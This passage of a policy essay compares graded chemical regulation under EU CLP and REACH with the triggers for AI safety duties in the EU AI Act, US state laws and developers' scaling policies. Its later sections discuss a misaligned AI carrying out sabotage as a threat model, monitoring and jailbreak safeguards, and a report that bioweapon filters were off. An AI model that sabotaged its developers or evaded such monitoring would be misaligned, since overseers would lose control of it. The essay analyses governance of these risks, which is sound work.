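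The restriction breaks even at p = 0.20. But the label has a net benefit of 9 at that point, so it is still the better choice. The restriction overtakes it when the extra harm averted is worth more than the extra cost:

(500 − 50)p > 100 − 1

450p > 99

p > 0.22

The ban breaks even at p = 0.40, where the restriction has a net benefit of 100. It becomes the best choice only at a higher probability:

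(1,000 − 500)p > 400 − 100

500p > 300

p > 0.60

The basic case for grading duties is that it lets officials act when the evidence is too weak to justify a ban. At a probability of 0.30, the restriction has a net benefit of 50 and the label 14, while a ban has a net loss of 100. If the law offered only a ban or nothing, officials would have to do nothing and forgo the restriction's benefit.

If L is 10,000 and everything else stays the same, the label requires 500p > 1, the restriction 4,500p > 99 and the ban 5,000p > 300.

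| Best choice | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Label** | Above 0.02 | Above 0.002 |
| **Restriction** | Above 0.22 | Above 0.022 |
| **Ban** | Above 0.60 | Above 0.06 |

If the probability is 0.10, a label is best when the possible loss is 1,000, and a ban is best when it is 10,000. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, so regulators cannot set duties from evidence grades alone. EU law partly accounts for this by setting different duties for different products. For example, it bans "suspected" carcinogens in toys but not in industrial solvents.

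The rule treats a 10% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 100, though many people would pay extra to avoid a rare disaster. It also doesn't account for who pays and who benefits.

### Why a category is not a probability

Applying the rule to CLP's categories would require turning "presumed" and "suspected" into numbers, and the criteria don't say how to do this. *The codification of hazard* quotes IARC's statement that its own terms, "probably" and "possibly" carcinogenic, have "no quantitative significance". "Probably" indicates only that the evidence is stronger than for "possibly". The wording still annoys critics such as Schachtman (2026), who titles one section of a legal critique of IARC "Non-Probable Probabilities".

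Category 2 can include both a substance with one worrying rat study and no other data, and a substance with two positive studies and several negative ones. An expert might assign the two quite different probabilities of being hazardous.

The probability also depends on how often animal tests give false alarms. Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016) report in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded* that when rodents were given the highest doses they could tolerate, about half of the chemicals tested increased tumour rates. They find it implausible that half of all chemicals in use cause cancer in people. Suppose only one in ten does, and the rodent test catches every one of them. Then 10 of every 100 chemicals are real hazards and 50 test positive, so the probability that a chemical that tests positive is a real hazard is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.20.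 With L at 1,000, that justifies a label but not a restriction. The 0.20 is only an illustration, because the true share is unknown and chemicals chosen for testing may be more suspect than average. But evidence from a second species or a known mechanism would clearly have to raise p a lot to bring it close to 1.

### The cost of being wrong

Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. RAC's experts face a similar decision when they judge whether animal results are convincing enough for Category 1B.

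One objection is that scientists should only report the probability and let officials decide what to do about it. Jeffrey (1956) argued similarly that scientists do not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Rudner had already replied that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. That is true, but a probability, or a rough range, is still more useful than a bare category because it lets officials weigh the consequences themselves instead of relying on the committee's view of how much evidence was enough.

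Judgements about error also enter long before the final report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours each time. For the third count, in 1990, a contractor assembled seven pathologists at the paper industry's request. They could not agree on every slide, so they decided by majority vote. The new count led Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

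A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancerous will produce false positives, which tend to lead to overregulation, while calling them all harmless will produce false negatives and tend to lead to underregulation. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally keep either habit from affecting the comparison. Blinding could not fully work here because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning that a pathologist would recognise.

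A stricter threshold for statistical significance involves the same trade-off, producing fewer false positives but more false negatives. Larger studies reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a single cancer study with 200 rats, 50 in each group. A study of that size can't reliably detect a one-percentage-point increase in cancer. If untreated rats never get the tumour and 1% of treated rats do, the chance that a group of 50 treated rats has no tumours is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

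Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that formal methods cannot settle some of the trade-offs in risk assessment. They are replying to a critic who wants to keep values out of it.

The problem is harder under CLP because about 20 laws use the same categories. If RAC demanded stronger evidence for category 1B because it triggers pesticide bans, some substances would also get weaker warning labels, even though a label should require much less evidence than a ban. It therefore seems better for RAC to apply one standard consistently and for lawmakers to choose which category triggers each duty.

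### The dispute over hazard-based duties

Boobis and colleagues accept that a hazard category can be a useful early warning that a chemical needs a closer look. They object that authorities often impose duties without considering how potent the chemical is or how much of it people encounter. In terms of the decision rule, the duties then depend on p but leave out most of L.

Pesticides are their best example. EU law requires companies to submit full data on toxicity and exposure for every use of a pesticide, but it excludes most Category 1A and 1B carcinogens regardless of what a full risk assessment would show. Since companies have to supply the data anyway, it is hard to see why regulators shouldn't use them.

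Boobis and colleagues' example of medicines is weaker. They argue that a hazard-based rule would have kept statins off the market. About 60% of the medicines tested in rodents gave positive results, yet regulators consider them safe for patients. But CLP doesn't cover finished medicines, and doctors control the dose, whereas nobody controls how long a person breathes in paint stripper in a small bathroom.

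They also warn that companies may replace a banned substance with one that is less well studied and possibly less safe. If L is 1,000 and harm from the replacement cuts the share of loss that a ban averts from 100% to 70%, while the restriction still averts 50%, then under the decision rule the ban is better than the restriction only when 200p exceeds 300. That would require a probability above 1.5, so the ban is never the best choice in this case.

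The same ten authors, one of whom works for the pesticide maker Syngenta, returned to the subject in *The codification of hazard*. They argue that the real dispute is between cruder and finer ways of describing a hazard:

- **Level 1** sorts substances into hazardous and not hazardous.
- **Level 2** sorts them into a few bands by potency, severity or both.
- **Level 3** places each one on a continuous scale, for example by working out a safe daily dose.

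*The codification of hazard* argues that level 1 makes sense only if no safe level of exposure can be found. When a single line separates a ban from no ban, each side also gathers evidence for its own case, as lawyers do. The paper puts the CMR classes at level 1 despite their three grades, because all three concern whether the substance can cause the harm. This describes the grades fairly but undervalues them, because officials who used potency bands to estimate L would still need evidence grades to judge p.

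Loomis and other IARC scientists answered the 2016 paper by Boobis and colleagues in a letter quoted in Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques*. They argued that the paper confused the scientific evaluation of hazards with the political process of managing risks, and largely left out studies of people, which measure the effects of real-world exposures. They called the demand for a full risk assessment before any action "a political stance, not a scientific one". They are right that this demand is political, but so is the decision to write a law that bans a substance as soon as it reaches a category.

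In their response, Boobis and colleagues allowed that IARC's method may have some value for poorly tested chemicals and for lifestyle factors, but they rejected it for "data-rich compounds that require regulatory approval". Food Packaging Forum points out that they did not say who should decide when a compound is data-rich.

Other defenders question the critics' motives. Infante, in *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, describes a campaign by businesses with an economic interest in IARC's findings, including pressure through members of the US Congress and attempts to undermine IARC's funding. Such a campaign is a good reason to check the critics' evidence carefully, but it doesn't address their point about potency.

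A better answer is that L is often very hard to estimate. *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), from ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, argues that authorities often don't know where a chemical is used, let alone how much of it reaches people from production to waste. For the most harmful substances in widely used products, the paper favours assuming a risk without calculating one.

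Its main example is bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. EFSA set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 2006. It cut this by a factor of 10 in 2015 and by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023, or about 200,000 in all. Anyone who had used the 2006 figure to show that a product was safe would have been badly wrong by the 2023 standard.

ChemSec weakens its case by overstating it, writing that cancer-causing substances can do harm at any dose. US regulators assume this for chemicals that damage genes, but Boobis and colleagues list several pesticides, including captan, that cause tumours in rodents only above a certain dose. ChemSec also finds no example of the EU "acting too early or too forcefully" on a harmful chemical, but such mistakes would be hard to spot because few people keep studying a substance after it leaves the market.

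Neither side's approach suits every product. Where companies must already measure exposure, as with pesticides, regulators have good reason to use the results. For a substance in thousands of household products, an estimate of exposure may be less reliable than the hazard category. The law already makes this distinction to a small extent. A pesticide ingredient in Category 1B can still be approved if exposure is negligible, while the REACH ban on sales to the public has no general exception of that kind.

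### Limits set by potency

CLP does take some account of potency, through the specific concentration limits that replace the ordinary ones for particular substances in mixtures. For carcinogens, the usual measure of potency is the T25, the daily dose that causes tumours in 25% of animals beyond those that would get them anyway. *The codification of hazard* gives the groups that an EU expert group defined:

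| Potency | T25, in mg per kg of body weight a day |
|---|---|
| **High** | Below 1 |
| **Medium** | 1 to 100 |
| **Low** | Above 100 |

Suppose half the rats given 40 milligrams of Solvent X per kilogram of body weight a day develop tumours, and no untreated rats do. If the share of rats with tumours rises in proportion to the dose, 20 milligrams would cause tumours in a quarter of them. The T25 is therefore 20 milligrams per kilogram a day, which gives the solvent medium potency.

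Assessors can then move the substance up a group if, for example, it damages genes, or down a group if they doubt that the tumours are relevant to people. They use the resulting group to set the substance's limit. The general limit of 0.1% can exaggerate the hazard of a mixture that contains a weak carcinogen.

This is only a partial answer to the critics. It changes how much of an ingredient a mixture can contain before the duties begin, but not what those duties are, and it makes no difference to a pure substance. The groups are also so broad that two carcinogens of "medium" potency can differ in potency by a factor of 100. *The codification of hazard* proposes using the same groups to set the categories themselves. Lawmakers could instead leave the categories alone and let potency influence the duties directly, which would keep the strength of the evidence visible.

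### When ignorance pays

Companies produce much of the evidence, so a scheme that imposes duties only when evidence exists gives them a reason not to look for it.

Suppose an untested substance has a 30% chance of being hazardous, L is 1,000, and no duties apply yet. If a perfect test shows that the substance is hazardous, a ban has a net benefit of 600, and if it shows that the substance is safe, nothing changes. The test is therefore worth 0.30 × 600, or 180, to society, minus its price.

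If the company bears the full cost of a ban, however, the same test gives it a 30% chance of losing 400, an expected loss of 120. It would gain almost nothing from a clean result, because its product already sells without a warning.

*Improving the incentives for toxicity testing* (Hansson and Rudén, 2003) concluded that the European classification system discouraged testing. It based this on the logic of the rules and on then-recent changes to the classification of individual substances. Wagner calls the general result an "ignorance equilibrium" in a 2004 law article. According to the article's abstract, reproduced in the Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, companies with a lot at stake also pay to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

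The US has had large gaps in its toxicity data. Its main chemicals law, passed in 1976, presumed that some 65,000 chemicals already in use were safe and did not require tests, according to Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once*. These included PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" that now contaminate water in many places. Grandjean (2005) cites a review of nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in very large amounts. Only 7% had a full set of public screening data on toxicity, and 43% had no basic toxicity data.

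A law can't rely on companies to acknowledge bad news about their products, though some do. A supplier of TPO, for example, wrote the first draft of the proposal that led to the chemical's ban in cosmetics.

### "No data, no market"

REACH tries to keep companies from benefiting from ignorance about their substances by making data a condition of sale. A company must register a substance and submit certain data before it may make or import one tonne or more of it a year. Larger tonnages require more data. *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step* (Rudén and Hansson, 2009) sets out the requirements at the time, and the table gives the main health tests.

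| Tonnes a year, per company | Main health tests added |
|---|---|
| **Under 1** | None; no registration |
| **1 to 10** | Single-dose poisoning, skin allergy and a bacterial test for gene damage, but for older substances only if there are signs of concern |
| **10 to 100** | Skin and eye irritation and more tests for gene damage; a 28-day animal study unless the company has grounds to omit it |
| **100 to 1,000** | A 90-day animal study and studies of fertility and development, unless the company has grounds to omit them |
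| **1,000 or more** | Possibly a cancer study, which the company may also have grounds to omit |

Requiring a test is itself a duty with a cost, so it makes sense to require more testing when L is larger. Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, and therefore to L, but it doesn't measure potency. Rudén and Hansson note that a small amount of a highly toxic substance can do more damage than a large amount of a mild one.

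The tonnage threshold also applies to each company separately. Ten companies could each sell 900 tonnes of the same solvent, 9,000 tonnes in all, without reaching the level at which authorities can ask for a cancer study. "No data, no market" is therefore true of basic data at best, and most substances can be sold without the data needed to classify them for cancer.

### Precautionary defaults

Another approach is to change what the law assumes while data are missing. Sandin and colleagues (2004), in *Precautionary defaults*, propose cautious assumptions that authorities use when they lack adequate information and replace once they have it. In its simplest form, this means treating an untested substance as hazardous until someone tests it. (A similar default is possible for AI models that nobody has evaluated.)

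How well this encourages testing depends on how strict the default is. The table continues the example of a substance with a 30% chance of being hazardous. If a test confirms the hazard, the substance is banned, which costs the company 400. If it doesn't, all duties end.

| Default for untested substances | Company's cost without a test | Expected cost after a test | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
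| **No duty** | 0 | 120 | No |
| **Restriction** | 100 | 120 | No |
| **Ban** | 400 | 120 | Yes, if the test costs less than 280 |

The restriction fails to prompt testing because the company would rather accept it than risk a ban. It would work for a company that puts the chance of a hazard at only 10%. The expected cost after a test would then be 40, so the company would gain from any test costing less than 60. Companies with probably harmless products would test them and companies with doubtful ones would not, so the authorities could treat a decision not to test as some evidence of a hazard.

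A ban gives the strongest incentive, but while it lasts it has a net cost, which is 100 at a probability of 0.30 and with L at 1,000. A standard cancer study takes two years. Applying the strictest default to every substance would also overwhelm laboratories. The EU originally expected companies to register about 30,000 substances under REACH. At $3 million each, one rat study per substance would cost $90 billion and use six million rats. If most products carried a cancer warning because nobody had tested them, people would soon stop reading it. Boobis and colleagues make a similar point about classifying too many substances in the top category.

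Hansson and Rudén (2008), in *A risk-neutral default for chemical risk management*, suggest a milder approach, worked out for acute toxicity. Authorities would assume that an untested substance has the average toxicity of the tested substances in its group. This is fairer to producers than assuming the worst, and more sensible than assuming no toxicity. But a company that suspects its product is more toxic than average would still gain by not testing it. Over time, the untested substances could come to be more toxic, on average, than the tested ones.

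The cheapest option is a label showing that data are missing. Hansson and Rudén proposed a question mark for this in 2003, and in 2009 they again called for a symbol to mark missing basic toxicity data. If such a label cost as little and worked as well as the one in the first example, it would be worth having when more than one untested substance in 50 was hazardous. But avoiding a label that costs 1 would hardly persuade a company to run a test with an expected loss of 120, unless customers began to avoid products with the symbol. Where the possible loss is large, the law would still have to require the test.

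## What triggers duties on AI developers now

An untested chemical usually carries few duties. By contrast, the EU's AI Act places safety duties on developers once they have used enough computing power to train a model, even if nobody has shown that the model can do serious harm. Laws in California and New York also start from computing power. Developers' own policies then set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. In 2025, three leading companies strengthened the safeguards on new models before establishing that the models had reached those thresholds.

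### The EU presumption

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets extra duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are mainly models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so nobody has to measure them first.

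Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission. When notifying, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must test the model (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

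In CLP, "presumed" rests largely on animal studies, but the AI Act's presumption is based on computing power and doesn't depend on any test of the model. Computing power is more like the tonnage bands in REACH, which determine how many tests a company must do. Both are easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Computing power is therefore a reasonable trigger for a duty to test, but it would be a poor trigger for a ban, and the Act does not use it to ban models.

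The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, based on criteria such as its size, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has reached 10,000 registered business users there, so a designation can reflect how widely people use a model as well as what it can do.

### From a suspicion to a withdrawal

Articles 90 to 93 set out what the Commission can do about a particular model. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, which appears in the table, is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

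| Step | Evidence needed | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert (Article 90)** | A panel of independent scientists has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | The Commission may use its powers to look into the matter |
| **Information (Article 91)** | No particular level of suspicion | The developer must supply documents |
| **Evaluation (Article 92)** | The documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert | The AI Office or experts it appoints may test the model |
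| **Mitigation (Article 93)** | The evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk | The Commission may request measures to reduce the risk |
| **Withdrawal (Article 93)** | No separate standard; the measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission may request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

The first step is close to the chemical grade "suspected". The panel must give reasons for its alert and describe the facts behind it, so a general worry about powerful AI would not be enough. A suspicion leads to an investigation, and a firmer concern can lead to safeguards.

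However, the test for withdrawal, the strongest measure, is the vaguest. The requirement of a "serious and substantiated concern" applies only to mitigation, although one would expect withdrawal to require at least as much evidence. EU judges would probably fill part of this gap, because EU measures must be proportionate. The titanium dioxide case also suggests that the Commission would have to show it had considered every relevant factor.

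The Commission can also decide at every step whether to act. A harmonised classification in Category 1B leads to a ban on the substance in cosmetics unless a company obtains a derogation, whereas an alert from the scientific panel may lead to no action. If a developer refuses a measure the Commission has requested, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can avoid a formal request by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

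### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law lets them use "multiple-tiered thresholds" but does not require it, and sets no capability threshold itself.

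A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies' thresholds some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to word them loosely. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a separate document for its statutory duties. The company's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary.

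New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that supported "a reasonable belief" that one had occurred, so they could not wait for proof. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments, enacted in 2026, dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

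Neither state therefore makes a developer's main duties depend on how strong the evidence of danger is. A company with a worrying test result must produce much the same documents as a company without one, and how it must respond to the result depends largely on its own policies.

### Three precautionary decisions in 2025

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All earlier Claude models had the baseline level, ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The policy allowed ASL-2 only for models "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds, so a model near a threshold needed ASL-3 even if Anthropic had not shown that the model had crossed it.

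The evidence included a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. It was described in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Participants with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic stated that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3. It also said in its launch announcement that it had clearly ruled out the risks for every earlier model but could no longer do so.

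Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway. It added classifiers, separate AI filters that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways to trick a model past its safeguards) and put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying out the weights, which are very large, would take a thief a long time. Anthropic reserved the right to relax the protections if later tests showed the model was below the threshold.

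OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for systems with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which includes meaningfully helping a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated the system as High as a precaution. The safeguards included training the system to refuse dangerous requests, banning users who tried to misuse it, and a monitor that first picked out conversations about biology and then judged whether an answer was dangerous. OpenAI took the same approach to its GPT-5 reasoning model in August.

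Google DeepMind's policy has an extra step, an alert that comes before a model reaches a "critical capability level". In the spring of 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert for cyberattacks. The company thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. In August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of some stages of making CBRN weapons to reach the alert for those weapons, and released the model with additional safeguards. An alert is a kind of intermediate grade, which in the cyber case required the company to prepare before the evidence justified the full response.

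### "Could not rule out" and "suspected"

People often describe all these decisions as cases in which a company "could not rule out" a dangerous ability. That is weaker than suspecting one, because a developer that has run no tests cannot rule out much but has no particular grounds for suspicion. Similarly, missing data alone would not put a chemical in Category 2 ("suspected").

Claude Opus 4 fits both descriptions, because Anthropic had not ruled out the need for ASL-3 and also had a trial in which the model helped people considerably. Google DeepMind's alerts were also based on positive results. OpenAI's phrase, no "definitive evidence", suggests the company had some evidence but did not consider it conclusive.

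The difference is harder to see when a model passes an easy test. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a dangerous ability, and all 20 pass a quick quiz about viruses. If 80% of the harmless models pass as well, that adds 64 passes, and the probability that a model with a pass is dangerous is

20 ÷ (20 + 64) = 0.24

The pass has barely changed the original probability of 0.20. If only 10% of the harmless models pass, the probability is much higher:

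20 ÷ (20 + 8) = 0.71

In the first case the developer can't rule out the ability but has little more reason to suspect it than before, while in the second it has good reason to suspect it. A fail would have ruled out the ability in both cases, because every dangerous model passes. An easy quiz can therefore be useful for years while models fail it, but the developer learns very little from it once they start to pass.

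The old RSP required ASL-3 safeguards whether a model's test results were alarming or uninformative, so it didn't need to separate the two. This was in effect a precautionary default of the kind Sandin and colleagues propose for chemicals. It gave Anthropic a reason to test, since only good evidence could justify the lighter safeguards. But it also meant that outsiders could not tell from the safety level how worried to be.

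### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026. Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) called preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company often could not tell whether they had passed it.

Its main example was biology, where it described a "zone of ambiguity". Claude models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

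A similar problem arose with research ability. The old policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In a note published two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Most of its automated tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

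Anthropic responded to that doubt with a graded duty. A model that crossed AI R&D-4 required an "affirmative case", in which the company identified the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explained how it had reduced them. To cover models it could not confidently place, Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for any new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It could therefore do some of the work before deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold.

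Anthropic had other reasons for version 3.0 besides ambiguity. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it was too uncertain itself to make a strong case to outsiders, and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubted that it could implement the highest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

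Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), add that if crossing a threshold can force a company to stop work, the company has a reason not to find that it has crossed it. Chemical companies have a similar reason not to test a substance, but an AI developer that judges its own models has more control over the finding.

### What version 3.0 changed

Under its old policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the policy as a "binary trigger" for stopping. That term fits the policy's consequences better than its test for evidence, since "sufficiently far away" had always left room for judgement.

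Version 3.0 removed the implied promise to pause. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The old policy would have required security against state-level thieves at a later stage, but version 3.0 only recommends it.

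For more capable models, the recommendations replace specific controls with a "strong argument" from developers that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic considers fixed lists too rigid for future models. An argument can also account for incomplete evidence, but it makes the standard less certain because reviewers may disagree about whether it is convincing. The policy acknowledges this and suggests that independent bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

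Version 3.0 also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public goals that are "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. In each Risk Report, the company assesses the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

### Critics and defenders

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought a pause would have been a believable sign of danger because the company would be giving something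 up, whereas a report that admits to high risk while the company carries on "will not trigger the same reaction".

They became more positive after studying the details. The old commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, so they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep, and they value the Risk Reports. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, accepts that giving up the implied commitment to pause was the biggest change. Anthropic's main defence is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

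That defence has some force, but it has little to do with ambiguous evidence. If competitors will carry on regardless, a company that pauses alone is at the same disadvantage however clear the evidence is. If the problem is unclear evidence, a company can add a grade for suspected abilities, with lighter duties, and keep the strict duties for clear cases. In Version 3.0, one reform addressed both problems, dealing with the uncertainty mostly through better reporting and with the competition by making the most burdensome safeguards conditional on what others do.

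Williams and Freund's most practical criticism is about who checks the reports. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public versions. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that would prevent readers from judging its conclusions.

### The thresholds now in force

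The RSP has changed four times since then. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. The two for chemical and biological weapons correspond to CB-1 and CB-2 in the company's system cards. The table shows what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold, but not its recommendations for the industry.

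| Threshold | Ability or use | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons (CB-1)** | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| **Novel weapons (CB-2)** | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Extend equally strong protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection |
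| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings** | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| **Automated research** | Replaces the company's researchers, or helps to double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, published reports with outside review |

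The rule on sabotage comes closest to grading by evidence. The industry recommendations require a developer to argue that its AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is "merely plausible", the argument can be fairly simple and rely on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need to restrict and monitor the models and show that they do not tend to deceive people. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

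Anthropic also suggests a graded scheme in the policy's entry on automated research. The company writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards, but it hasn't yet defined any.

### How the latest system cards treat doubt

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 abilities but fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said instead that the company "treats" that model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, partly because it shared several weaknesses that had counted against CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Treating a model as having an ability is a decision about safeguards, and doesn't necessarily mean the company has proved the ability.

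Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 the same "expanded biological safeguards" as its Fable models. These look much like the safeguards the policy plans for CB-2, so Anthropic seems to apply at least some of the protection before it accepts that a model has reached the threshold. The cards do not state how much evidence Anthropic would need to remove these safeguards.

In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

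Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology and hacking. Organisations must apply to use Mythos, which is more permissive. This resembles the REACH rule that reserves some carcinogens for professional users. The evidence about the model is the same for both groups, but the likely harm differs.

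Anthropic assesses sabotage using grades of risk instead of a threshold. The sabotage chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, consists of eight claims with wording such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The September card for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The policy attaches no particular duty to the difference between the two ratings.

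Deciding that a model needs a safeguard also doesn't ensure that the safeguard is on everywhere. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

### Crossing a threshold before the model exists

The threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on one number. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. A doubling means achieving in one year what would normally take two. If models usually become nine times as capable each year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, two normal years multiply to

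9 × 9 = 81

so a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a single year, not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Version 3.4 clarified that it would not be enough for AI to offset a slowdown from other causes and keep the overall pace the same.

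In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. When the estimate is this close to 2, giving it with its range of error is much more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

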